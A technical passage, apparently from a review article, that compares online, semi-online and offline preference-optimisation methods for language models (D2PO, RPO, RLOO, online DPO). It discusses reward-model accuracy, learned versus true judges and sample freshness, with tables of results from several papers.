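$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

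For example, if $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline training needs about a million pairs and on-policy training about 39,000. Poor coverage increases the number of pairs both methods need, but in offline training it also increases the number of extra pairs needed for each gain in precision. The offline figure is a worst case, so the difference could be smaller on an easier problem.

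The analysis also suggests that, under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, a labelling budget is best spent on large batches in the first round, when coverage is worst, and in the last, when precision matters most. Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that draws half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to cover the possible responses well. In theory, this sampler needs only two rounds and removes the dependence on the starting policy's coverage.

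These results require Bradley-Terry preferences, policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features up to a normalising constant, and a target that such policies can represent. They also assume that the oracle labels new pairs according to the true preferences. Kim and colleagues note that with an inexact oracle, the policy converges to the oracle's preferences instead. So with a frozen proxy, on-policy sampling reduces the number of proxy labels needed, but the policy still approaches the proxy's optimum.

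## The D2PO experiments: one fixed reward model under DPO and under PPO

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a policy can improve with a frozen reward model, and what changes if the reward model keeps learning from a few new gold labels. PPO and online DPO used the same frozen model, so the comparison between them is unusually direct. D2PO stands for discriminator-guided DPO, where the discriminator is whichever model judges the responses.

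### Four tasks with known gold rewards

In most of the tests, a program computes the gold reward exactly, so no learned model has to stand in for the truth.

| Task | Gold reward | Source of the first preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unique nouns | number of different nouns in a 50-token response | UltraFeedback |
| Word collection | how many of 30 common words appear in a 50-word response | UltraFeedback |
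| Contrastive distillation | log-probability of the text under a larger model minus that under a smaller one | samples from the smaller model |
| Arithmetic | minus the total edit distance from the correct working, so 0 is perfect | random generation |

The policy was OPT-125M on the first three tasks and, on arithmetic, OPT-1.3B fine-tuned beforehand on 500,000 worked expressions. Singhal and colleagues trained with LoRA, which updates small added matrices instead of all the weights. They report that using LoRA made no difference to DPO or reward-model training in early tests.

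These gold rewards don't depend on whether a response makes sense. In one of the paper's examples, the response to a request for a time-tracking app is a string of unconnected nouns, and it scores 40. A policy can therefore drift into nonsense without losing reward, so the tasks measure how well a method optimises a reward but provide little evidence of whether it preserves good writing.

### PPO and online DPO with the same reward model

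For the first comparison, each task had 50,000 preference pairs. Offline DPO trained on the pairs directly. PPO and online DPO both used a reward model fitted to the same pairs. PPO used it for its rewards, and online DPO used it to pick the winner of two fresh samples. The table gives the final gold reward.

| Task | Offline DPO | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique nouns | 12 | 24.9 | 33.2 |
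| Word collection | 6.9 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Contrastive distillation | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Arithmetic | −17.1 | −13.2 | −3.5 |

Online DPO did best on every task. Its lead over offline DPO fits the earlier evidence that fresh samples help. Its lead over PPO is more surprising, because both methods trained on fresh samples and used the same proxy, differing only in how they turned its scores into updates.

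Singhal and colleagues report that the DPO objective was generally more stable. One possible reason is that hard labels depend only on which response scores higher, while PPO also depends on the scale of the scores and on a value model learned during the run. A stronger KL penalty is a less likely explanation, because at the paper's coefficient of 0.05 the penalty would hardly restrain PPO unless the proxy's scores covered a very narrow range.

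The paper doesn't report the number of runs or the spread of these scores, so the differences on word collection could be noise. It also doesn't report the starting policy's scores alongside them, so PPO's −0.20 on contrastive distillation might mean that it learned little, or that it overoptimised the proxy and ended up worse than it began.

The biggest uncertainty is how well PPO was tuned. The appendix says that the KL coefficient and batch size mattered most for stable training, and gives one policy learning rate for all the methods. It lists scores for eight configurations of online DPO with gold labels, but has no such table for PPO. Singhal and colleagues' notes on their code explain how to run online DPO and D2PO on a modified PPO trainer, but don't include a recipe for the PPO baseline. Sharing a trainer removes many incidental differences between the methods, but settings that suit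 DPO may not suit PPO. The results show that online DPO can beat PPO with the same reward model, but they need checking against comparisons with a carefully tuned PPO.

### How the fixed reward model loses accuracy

Singhal and colleagues then measured the reward model's accuracy during the online DPO runs. At intervals, they sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and counted how often the reward model and the gold reward scored the same response higher, leaving out ties. On most tasks this accuracy fell as training went on, most clearly on word collection and arithmetic. At some points it was about 50%, which is no better than chance.

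A reward model's accuracy can fall even if its errors haven't grown. As a policy improves, its responses may become more alike in quality, which makes them harder to rank. In the earlier example with normally distributed rewards and errors, the proxy ranked two random responses correctly 75% of the time. If the spread of gold rewards halves while the errors stay the same size, accuracy drops to 65%, and at a quarter of the original spread it is 58%.

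But harder pairs can't be the whole explanation, because the better response was still recognisable. In the D2PO runs, a reward model that kept receiving new gold labels stayed above chance, and sometimes improved, on samples where the original, frozen reward model generally did worse.

Low accuracy late in a run also doesn't undo what the policy learned earlier. Arithmetic had one of the clearest declines in accuracy, yet online DPO finished far ahead of the other two methods on that task. The decline limits how much more the policy can improve and is a reason to stop early.

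Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why a larger dataset of the same kind may not prevent this. If a reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, training makes it most accurate on the responses that are common in its data. Once the policy writes different responses, different reward model parameters would fit them better. Even with unlimited comparisons from the starting checkpoint, the reward model would still converge to the parameters that best fit that checkpoint's responses.

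Their remedy reuses the old labels. They retrain the reward model partway through the run, giving each old pair a weight based on how much more likely the current policy $\pi_i$ is to write it than the starting policy $\pi_1$ was:

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}$$

They tested this with PPO on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. Averaged over three seeds, the win rate against the dataset's summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%.

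The reweighting may not explain much of this gain. Raw weights vary wildly, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which meant that a pair that had become a million times more likely counted only about 1.4% more. They also moved the KL reference to the current policy each time they retrained the reward model. In a single-seed test, the full method raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 71.7%. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised it to 67.5%, about two thirds of that improvement.

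### Updating the reward model during the run

D2PO instead buys new gold labels, and spends them on what the policy is currently writing. A run goes as follows.

1. Train a reward model on 1,600 gold-labelled pairs, and start the policy with offline DPO on the same pairs.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy. The reward model names the winner, and the policy takes a DPO step.
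3. After a set number of samples, choose a few of the recent pairs, either at random or because the reward model scored the two responses almost equally.
4. Get gold labels for these pairs.
5. Update the reward model on the new gold labels, and train the policy on them too.
6. Discard the pool of recent pairs and return to step 2.

The reward model learns only from gold labels, while the policy learns mostly from the reward model's labels. On word collection, the reward model labelled 32 pairs for every 2 gold labels, for a total of 64,000 proxy labels and 4,000 gold labels. Updating the reward model with gold labels during training avoids a limit of using a frozen proxy, where new samples add no information about the gold reward.

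Which responses received gold labels mattered a great deal. On word collection, online DPO reached 7.8 with a reward model fitted to 50,000 existing pairs. With gold labels alone, it reached 16.2 using only 4,000 labels on the policy's own samples, after the same 1,600-pair start as D2PO. Part of this gap is specific to the task, though. The code notes describe building preference data by rescoring existing UltraFeedback pairs, which came from much more capable models, so the frozen reward model may have been a poor match for a 125-million-parameter policy from the first update.

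The reward model adds variety by turning the same few gold labels into thousands of different training pairs. Without it, a policy has to train on each label several times to make as many updates as D2PO, and Singhal and colleagues found that too many passes lower the score. Four passes over each batch gave the score of 16.2, compared with 12.1 for one pass, 12.3 for eight and 2.1 for sixteen. Mixing in older labelled pairs didn't help.

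On word collection and contrastive distillation, D2PO reached a higher gold reward than online DPO with gold labels. It reached the maximum sooner on unique nouns and had no clear advantage on arithmetic. Each curve is an average of three runs.

The paper's main example of the saving is from word collection, where D2PO reportedly needed 100 gold labels to reach a score of about 35, compared with 300 without the reward model. But the maximum score on word collection is 30, so the example probably comes from the unique nouns task, where 35 would fit. The counts also leave out the 1,600 labels at the start. Including them, the totals are 1,700 and 1,900, a saving of about a tenth.

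### The policy as its own judge

A DPO policy has an implicit reward, so it could label its own samples without a reward model. Singhal and colleagues compared three ways to label samples within D2PO: with the usual reward model, with a separate model trained with DPO on only the gold labels, and with the policy itself.

The two separate judges did about equally well. When the policy was the judge, training failed to converge on the unique nouns and arithmetic tasks and did poorly on word collection. The policy was the best of the three judges on contrastive distillation, although training failed there too when a smaller share of the labels were gold. It may have done better on that task because the gold reward is a difference of log-probabilities, the same form as the implicit reward.

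Singhal and colleagues suspect that noisy labels feed back into the judge. The DPO gradient shows how. If the implicit reward ranks response 1 above response 2, the policy labels response 1 the winner, and the update widens the gap even if the ranking is wrong. Only the gold labels, a small minority, can reverse a mistake. A separate judge doesn't have this problem because it never trains on its own labels.

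In a small side experiment on how quickly each kind of judge adapts, Singhal and colleagues took samples from early in the D2PO runs and gave each judge 5 or 50 new gold labels. On contrastive distillation, five labels raised the reward model's accuracy from 43% to 57%, while the DPO-trained judge stayed at 44%. On unique nouns, the reward model rose from 48% to 56.5%, and the DPO-trained judge stayed at 54%. With test sets of 250 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of around 6 points, and all the accuracies are close to chance.

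Implicit rewards were also less accurate than separate reward models in Swamy and colleagues' experiments, and *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports a consistent gap for models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the gap to implicit rewards' greater dependence on wording. An explicit reward model scores a response from an internal representation of the whole response, which tends to reflect meaning. The implicit reward is a sum over the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one response can lower it for a paraphrase.

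They demonstrated this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Both explicit and implicit reward models learned perfectly to prefer a few handwritten expressions of agreement. When the test responses were paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. The weakness is specific to changes in wording, since the implicit models did as well or better when both kinds were trained on general chat and tested on mathematics or code.

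Razin and colleagues also dispute the idea that implicit rewards are inaccurate because judging a response is easier than generating one. Singhal and colleagues start from a similar hypothesis, and Swamy and colleagues later based their account of online training on it. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit reward models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, and finding one is believed to be hard. The implicit reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit one on 98.0%, although the model behind the implicit reward couldn't generate a single correct cycle, so a policy can evidently learn to judge without learning to generate. This removes one proposed reason for the inaccuracy of implicit rewards, but the experiment didn't test whether online training helps more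 when judging is easier.

### Mixed results in chat

Singhal and colleagues also tried D2PO on ordinary chat prompts with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. One gold judge was GPT-4, with a budget of 500 new labels ($60 per run). The other was Eurus, a strong open reward model at the time, with a budget of 3,000 labels. D2PO improved more than the alternatives according to each judge's scores. Early in the Eurus run, its reward model was also more accurate than the frozen one, though the benefit was smaller than on the synthetic tasks.

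An outside benchmark gave a different picture. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 7.34% |
| Online DPO, fixed reward model | 8.10% |
| Online DPO, GPT-4 labels | 6.37% |
| D2PO, GPT-4 labels | 8.26% |
| Online DPO, Eurus labels | 10.43% |
| D2PO, Eurus labels | 6.34% |

Two of the five trained models, including D2PO with Eurus, scored below the starting policy, although Singhal and colleagues write that performance at least didn't degrade. They point out that Eurus and the benchmark may reward different things. If so, Eurus is only a proxy for good chat, and optimising it more efficiently needn't help. They also chose checkpoints by gold reward for online DPO but by the reward model's score for D2PO. The table gives one score per method, and the scores differ by a few points, so it can't show which method is better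 for chat.

### Updating the reward model at larger scale

The paper lists PPO with an updated reward model among its conditions but reports no score for it, which leaves open whether updating the reward model helps only in combination with the DPO loss. Later work at Google DeepMind suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on DPO. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy with a variant of REINFORCE, updating both the policy and the reward model after every 64 labelled pairs. A much larger reward model, trained on human feedback, simulated the human choices and judged the results.

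With fewer than 20,000 labels, their full method matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000 labels on samples from the starting checkpoint. Updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model, did somewhat better than the conventional pipeline but clearly worse than their online method. The paper's figure of a thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

Part of the gain came from choosing which pairs to label. The reward model had 100 additional small output networks, and the method picked the pair on which their predictions disagreed most. In D2PO, picking the pairs with the closest scores worked about as well as picking at random. Close scores can mean that the reward model's prediction is uncertain, or that the two responses are equally good, in which case a label adds little information. Disagreement between networks is a better sign that a label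 would improve the reward model.

Updating the reward model didn't make training stable by itself. Asghari and colleagues found that the win rate eventually fell sharply unless they lowered the learning rate or stopped early, both of which cost performance. Their solution was to add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the training signal for every response, so that a response $y$ compared with $y'$ has the weight

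$$p(y\succ y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate that $y$ wins. If the samples came exactly from the policy, this constant would cancel out on average, because $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero. But the method samples only from the five likeliest tokens at each step, and some of its training pairs are the best and worst of 16 responses. The constant therefore probably works by keeping probability on text that the policy already considers likely, which offsets some of the side effects of pushing losing responses down.

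Some newer methods update the reward model without collecting new labels. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model scores a group of the policy's responses, drops the ambiguous ones, and trains on the rest as positive and negative examples. This may help the reward model adapt to the policy's current style. But a response that it confidently overrates becomes a positive example, with no gold label to correct the error. A policy that judges its own responses has the same problem.

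## NVIDIA's experiment with a true and a learned judge

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) measured how much worse online methods perform when the judge is learned. They tested two online losses, each with the true judge, which defined success, and with a reward model trained on that judge's labels. The better of the two losses beat offline DPO when it used the true judge, but both did much worse than offline DPO when they used the learned one.

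### Matching the size of the gap

The losses in the experiment belong to a family called reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which NVIDIA first described in the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). A reward model had ranked the responses in most of Nemotron-4's preference pairs. Some losing responses were nearly as good as the winners and others were far worse, but DPO widened the gap in both cases. According to the report, this caused overfitting and made the model "unlearn" good responses that had narrowly lost.

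RPO gives the implicit-reward gap a target instead. For two responses to the same prompt, let

$$a = \hat r(y_1) - \hat r(y_2), \qquad b = \eta\,\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\eta$ sets the scale. The loss is a distance between $a$ and $b$. Sun and colleagues use two distances:

$$\text{squared: } \tfrac12(a-b)^2 \qquad \text{backward KL: } \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(a)}$$

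Both are zero only when the gaps match. The backward KL compares two predictions of which response wins, so it is unrelated to the KL divergence that measures drift. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the policy, the backward KL equals the DPO loss with the two possible labels weighted by $\sigma(b)$ and $1-\sigma(b)$.

DPO with hard labels is the case of an infinite target gap. As $b$ goes to infinity, $\sigma(b)$ goes to 1, the second term of the backward KL vanishes, and the first becomes $-\log\sigma(a)$, the DPO loss. Because the target is infinite, training on hard labels has no finite endpoint. IPO is the squared distance with the target fixed at $b = \tfrac12$ for every pair.

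The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two responses apart, leaving out a common factor of $\beta$. A negative number means the update brings them closer together.

| Implicit gap $a$ | Target gap $b$ | DPO, response 1 wins | Backward KL | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.02 | −0.10 | −2 |

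DPO pushes equally hard on a near-tie and a clear win, and it keeps pushing after the gap has passed the target. The other two losses stop pushing at the target and pull the gap back if it overshoots. The backward KL's gradient with respect to the gap never exceeds 1 in size, while the squared loss's gradient has no upper limit.

### How the squared loss becomes RLOO

With $K$ responses per prompt, Sun and colleagues use a leave-one-out version of the squared loss, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other $K-1$. If the policy has just sampled these responses, a gradient step on this loss is the same as a reinforcement learning step with RLOO. The derivation takes four steps, with $\eta = 1$.

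1. RLOO subtracts the KL penalty from each response's reward and compares the result with the average for the other responses:

$$R_k = r(x,y_k) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)}, \qquad A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}R_j$$

2. The squared loss compares implicit and explicit rewards, each measured against the average of the others. For response $k$, the implicit value minus the explicit value is exactly $-A_k$, so the loss is $L = \tfrac12\sum_k A_k^2$.

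3. Treat the sampled responses as fixed data and differentiate. The reward model's scores are constants, so only the log-probabilities contribute:

$$-\nabla L = \beta\sum_k A_k\Big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\Big)$$

4. The $A_k$ add up to zero, which lets the terms for each response be collected:

$$-\nabla L = \frac{\beta K}{K-1}\sum_k A_k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$$

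RLOO's own step is $\frac1K\sum_k A_k\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)$. The two steps differ only by a constant factor, which has little effect here because the experiments use Adam, an optimiser that rescales its gradients.

The two methods make the same update, although one looks like regression on reward gaps and the other like reinforcement learning. Richter, Boustati and colleagues had already derived this identity in *VarGrad* (2020) for approximating probability distributions, and Tang and colleagues pointed out the connection when they unified the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. The identity doesn't extend to PPO, which assigns credit to individual tokens, whereas RPO works with whole responses.

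The equivalence also requires on-policy samples. In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used samples from the reference policy on a small problem. The squared loss still reached the KL-regularised optimum, but a standard policy gradient with a KL penalty converged to a different policy.

### Two judges and one set of pairs

Sun and colleagues used Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a 340-billion-parameter reward model, as the true judge in place of human labellers. They chose it over a standard benchmark because benchmark scores were too noisy. In a trial run, the judge's average score rose clearly during training, while the score on MT-Bench, a popular chat benchmark, fluctuated too much to show a trend.

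The policies were Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 example answers. Sun and colleagues took 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations and sampled several responses to each from the starting checkpoint. For each prompt, they paired the response that the true judge scored highest with a random other one. Offline DPO and the learned judge both trained on these pairs, and the learned judge started from the same checkpoint as the policy.

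Offline DPO and online training with the learned judge therefore used the same preference dataset. DPO trained directly on the true judge's labels, while the online policy learned from a model trained to imitate those labels.

The table gives win rates over the starting checkpoint on 1,024 held-out prompts from the same source. The true judge decided every comparison. All the methods except DPO used four responses per prompt.

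| Method | Judge used in training | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | true | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline backward KL | true | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| Offline squared | true | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| Online backward KL | true | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Online squared (RLOO) | true | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| Online backward KL | learned | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Online squared (RLOO) | learned | 57.3% | 52.6% |

With the backward-KL loss, policies scored 21 points lower at 8B and 33 points lower at 70B when the learned judge replaced the true one. With the learned judge, the choice of loss made almost no difference. The ranking was the same on AlpacaEval prompts, which came from a different source. The 8B policy won 77.9% of the time after online training with the true judge, 71.6% after offline DPO and 58.5% after online training with the learned judge.

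The 8B figures are averages of three runs, with margins of error below 2 points. Each 70B figure comes from a single run, with a margin of error of up to 3 points from the limited number of prompts alone. The 70B policies trained with the learned judge were therefore barely distinguishable from their starting checkpoint.

With the true judge, the online backward-KL loss won despite using fewer labels than offline training. A 70B run lasted at most 250 updates of 64 prompts, so the judge scored at most 64,000 training responses, compared with at least 240,000 to build the offline pairs. The online scores were probably more useful because they were for the current policy's responses, which fits DeepMind's finding that the timing of the pairs matters.

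### The learned reward rises while the true reward falls

Sun and colleagues plotted both judges' scores during online training with the learned judge. The learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell, a clear case of overoptimisation.

The win rates in the table understate the problem because Sun and colleagues chose each method's best settings and checkpoint using the true judge's scores on separate validation prompts. The 57.3% comes from near the peak of the true reward. Someone with only the preference pairs would see the learned reward rising and might well train past that peak.

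In DeepMind's comparison at equal drift, online training did better even with a learned proxy, perhaps because that proxy came from the same model family as the gold judge. At NVIDIA, an 8-billion-parameter model had to imitate a 340-billion-parameter one on open-ended chat, and Sun and colleagues don't report how accurately it did so. They call the way they trained the reward model naive and leave better methods to future work. A stronger learned judge might have reversed the ranking.

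Even a judge that was accurate at the start could have become less accurate as the policy changed, as happened in the D2PO runs. The KL penalty was also too weak to keep the policy near the reference. By the argument for sampled labels, the endpoint of the backward-KL loss is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{\eta r/\beta}$, so the effective KL coefficient is $\beta/\eta$. For the 70B policies, Sun and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.003 to 0.01 and of $\eta$ from 10 to 30, which gives an effective coefficient between 0.0001 and 0.001. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, the target gap between their log-ratios is then 100 to 1,000 nats. For comparison, online training with the true judge raised the 70B policy's average reward by 0.45. The learning rate and the stopping time must have been the main limits on drift.

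*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a reason to worry about such weak penalties. It compares the optimal policies for a proxy and for the gold reward, and finds that the proxy's effect grows exponentially as the KL penalty shrinks. But a run of 250 updates stops long before either optimum, so the theory doesn't show how much of NVIDIA's loss came from the weak penalty.

### A learned judge can look better at first

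Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, used RLOO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on either a gold reward model or proxies fitted to its labels, with all rewards on the same scale. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner in the proxy runs and sometimes fell.

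The spread of the scores explains this. RLOO learns from the differences between the rewards of the policy's own samples, so a judge that gives them all similar scores produces only a small update, however accurate its ranking. The gold model's scores for the starting policy's samples had a variance of 0.26. The proxy trained only on pairs from that policy had a variance of 0.63, although it ranked just 66% of such pairs correctly. Razin and colleagues also compressed the gold scores without changing their order. The resulting judge was still perfectly accurate, but the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate proxies.

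Compressing the scores wouldn't affect DPO with hard labels. With losses that use the size of the score gap, however, a proxy that does better in a short run may do worse in a longer one.

### Why some RLOO runs broke down

Several of NVIDIA's RLOO runs also crashed partway through training, while every backward-KL run stayed stable. In Sun and colleagues' learning curves, the backward-KL loss raised the reward faster and with less drift than RLOO, until the RLOO run broke down.

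These two runs used the true judge, so there was no proxy to exploit. The runs failed because training collapsed, not because of overoptimisation, and a better reward model wouldn't have prevented it.

The shape of the losses may explain this. In RLOO, the weight on a response is proportional to the mismatch between its implicit and explicit rewards, so one response with an extreme log ratio can dominate an update. With the backward KL, the weight is the difference between two probabilities, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Sun and colleagues compare this to GRPO, which also normalises the rewards within a group of responses. They didn't test whether the shape of the losses was the cause.

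The comparison was also somewhat uneven. At 70B, Sun and colleagues tuned both $\beta$ and $\eta$ for the backward-KL loss but only $\beta$ for RLOO, because changing $\eta$ in RLOO has the same effect as changing $\beta$. They ran both losses at one fixed learning rate. At 8B, where they also tuned the learning rate, the two losses finished within a point of each other on the held-out prompts, though the backward KL led by 3 points on the AlpacaEval prompts. A lower learning rate might have rescued the 70B runs. Ahmadian and colleagues had found RLOO fairly insensitive to the strength of the KL penalty, but with much smaller models.

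### What the true-judge result leaves open

An online result with the true judge is weak evidence of how a method will perform when trained on a proxy. Many studies label the training pairs and evaluate the policy with the same reward model, as Shi and colleagues did when they compared samplers. Their results correspond to NVIDIA's 78.6% with the true judge, not its 57.3% with the learned one. Such studies can show which method optimises a given score best, but the ranking may change when the score only approximates the goal. In NVIDIA's 70B runs, the backward-KL loss led RLOO by 7 points with the true judge and by 0.3 with the learned one.

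The true-judge result applies directly when training can use the real criterion, such as a program that checks answers. Sun and colleagues recommend online training in that case, or when a strong reward model is available. They recommend repeated rounds of offline training on new pairs for teams that can keep collecting human labels.

### Later successes with learned reward models

NVIDIA later used online RPO with a learned reward model, as *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes. The policy had 49 billion parameters and the reward model 70 billion. Two rounds of 500 steps raised the score on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, from 69.1 to 88.1. Scores also rose on all the other benchmarks except IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. The gains in mathematics and code can't be explained by the reward model and a judge preferring the same kinds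 of answers.

The KL penalty in these runs was even weaker, with $\beta = 0.00001$ and $\eta = 3$. Online training on a proxy can therefore work with a weak penalty, at least with a strong reward model and a limited number of steps.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison of online and offline training on a proxy. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 examples of how users reacted to chatbot responses, for instance by thanking the chatbot or pointing out an error. They used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on 20,000 prompts. For the offline run, they sampled four responses to each prompt from the starting checkpoint and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. For the online run, they sampled eight responses from the current policy. They chose online DPO over reinforcement learning because reinforcement learning was resource-intensive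 and hard to stabilise.

| Training | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 33.1 | 83.6 | 49.6 |
| Offline DPO, WildReward | 55.4 | 33.8 | 84.3 | 48.6 |
| Online DPO, ArmoRM | 57.7 | 37.9 | 86.7 | 49.4 |
| Online DPO, WildReward | 63.5 | 41.3 | 87.9 | 51.6 |

When the same learned reward model labeled the pairs for both methods, online training clearly beat offline training. This doesn't conflict with NVIDIA's result, because NVIDIA's offline policy had the true judge's labels and this one had only the proxy's. If a proxy has to label the pairs, it seems better to have it label fresh samples. The difference between four and eight responses may account for some of the gain, though, since the best and worst of eight are further apart. Replacing the reward model ArmoRM, an existing open model, with WildReward also added nearly 6 points on Arena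 Hard.

The largest gains were on Arena Hard and AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o-mini was the judge. Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, had turned users' messages into satisfaction labels for the reward model. When a message was unclear, the labeling instructions allowed gpt-oss-120b to rate the quality of the chatbot's response instead. The reward model may therefore have learned some of gpt-oss-120b's preferences, which GPT-4o-mini could share. The improvement on GSM8K, from 83.6% to 87.9%, is smaller but less likely to reflect shared preferences, because those problems have known answers.

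Peng and colleagues report only the final scores, which can't show whether the policy was still improving or had already passed its peak. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows such a peak in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning on a learned Skywork reward model. After 150 steps with the DPPO method, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had risen from 59.4% to 80.9%. By step 450 the learned reward had climbed from 51 to 70, but the checkpoints after step 150 scored lower on AlpacaEval.

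## Meta's and Mila's experiments on how fresh the samples must be

Fully online training is slow because the policy has to generate new responses before every update. If slightly older samples work as well, developers can generate many responses in parallel, or generate the next batch while training on the last one. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested the effect of updating the generating model's weights less often. Researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, had earlier tested how well PPO, RLOO and online DPO learn from older samples.

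### Refreshing the generator less often

Lanchantin and colleagues kept two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one that they trained and one, the generator, that wrote the responses. Every $s$ updates, they copied the trained weights to the generator. Training is online at $s = 1$, offline if the generator never changes, and semi-online in between. They also ran GRPO, but only at $s = 1$, because they considered its theory unclear for older samples.

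The chat runs used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The proxy was Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model. DPO treated the highest-scoring response to each prompt as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena Hard, each from two judges.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena Hard, GPT-4o |
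|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO came last among the trained models in every column, usually by a wide margin. All these DPO runs used the same proxy and fixed reference, so the difference comes from the samples.

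The order of the other methods is less certain. On Arena Hard, online DPO scored about 4 points above GRPO with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but about 4 points below it with GPT-4o. Semi-online DPO with a refresh every 10 updates scored close to online DPO with GPT-4-1106, but 7 points below it with GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval results support semi-online training more consistently.

Lanchantin and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its length-normalised proxy reward on 470 held-out prompts. A developer without a gold judge could do the same, whereas Sun and colleagues had used the gold judge to choose theirs. But the table reports only one checkpoint per run, so it can't show whether the benchmark scores had peaked earlier.

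For mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known one, so there was no learned reward model to exploit. DPO paired a random correct response with a random incorrect one and skipped prompts where all the responses were correct or all were wrong.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
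| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Samples from a generator up to 100 updates old worked as well as fresh ones. The standard errors are 1 to 2 points on MATH-500 and 4 to 7 on AMC23, and they cover variation across repeated samples of answers, not across training runs. The small differences between the online and semi-online methods are therefore weak evidence that either is better.

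The gap between offline and online training is harder to interpret in mathematics than in chat because the mathematics runs differed in more than the freshness of their samples. The online and semi-online runs updated the reference model along with the generator, while offline DPO kept the original reference model.

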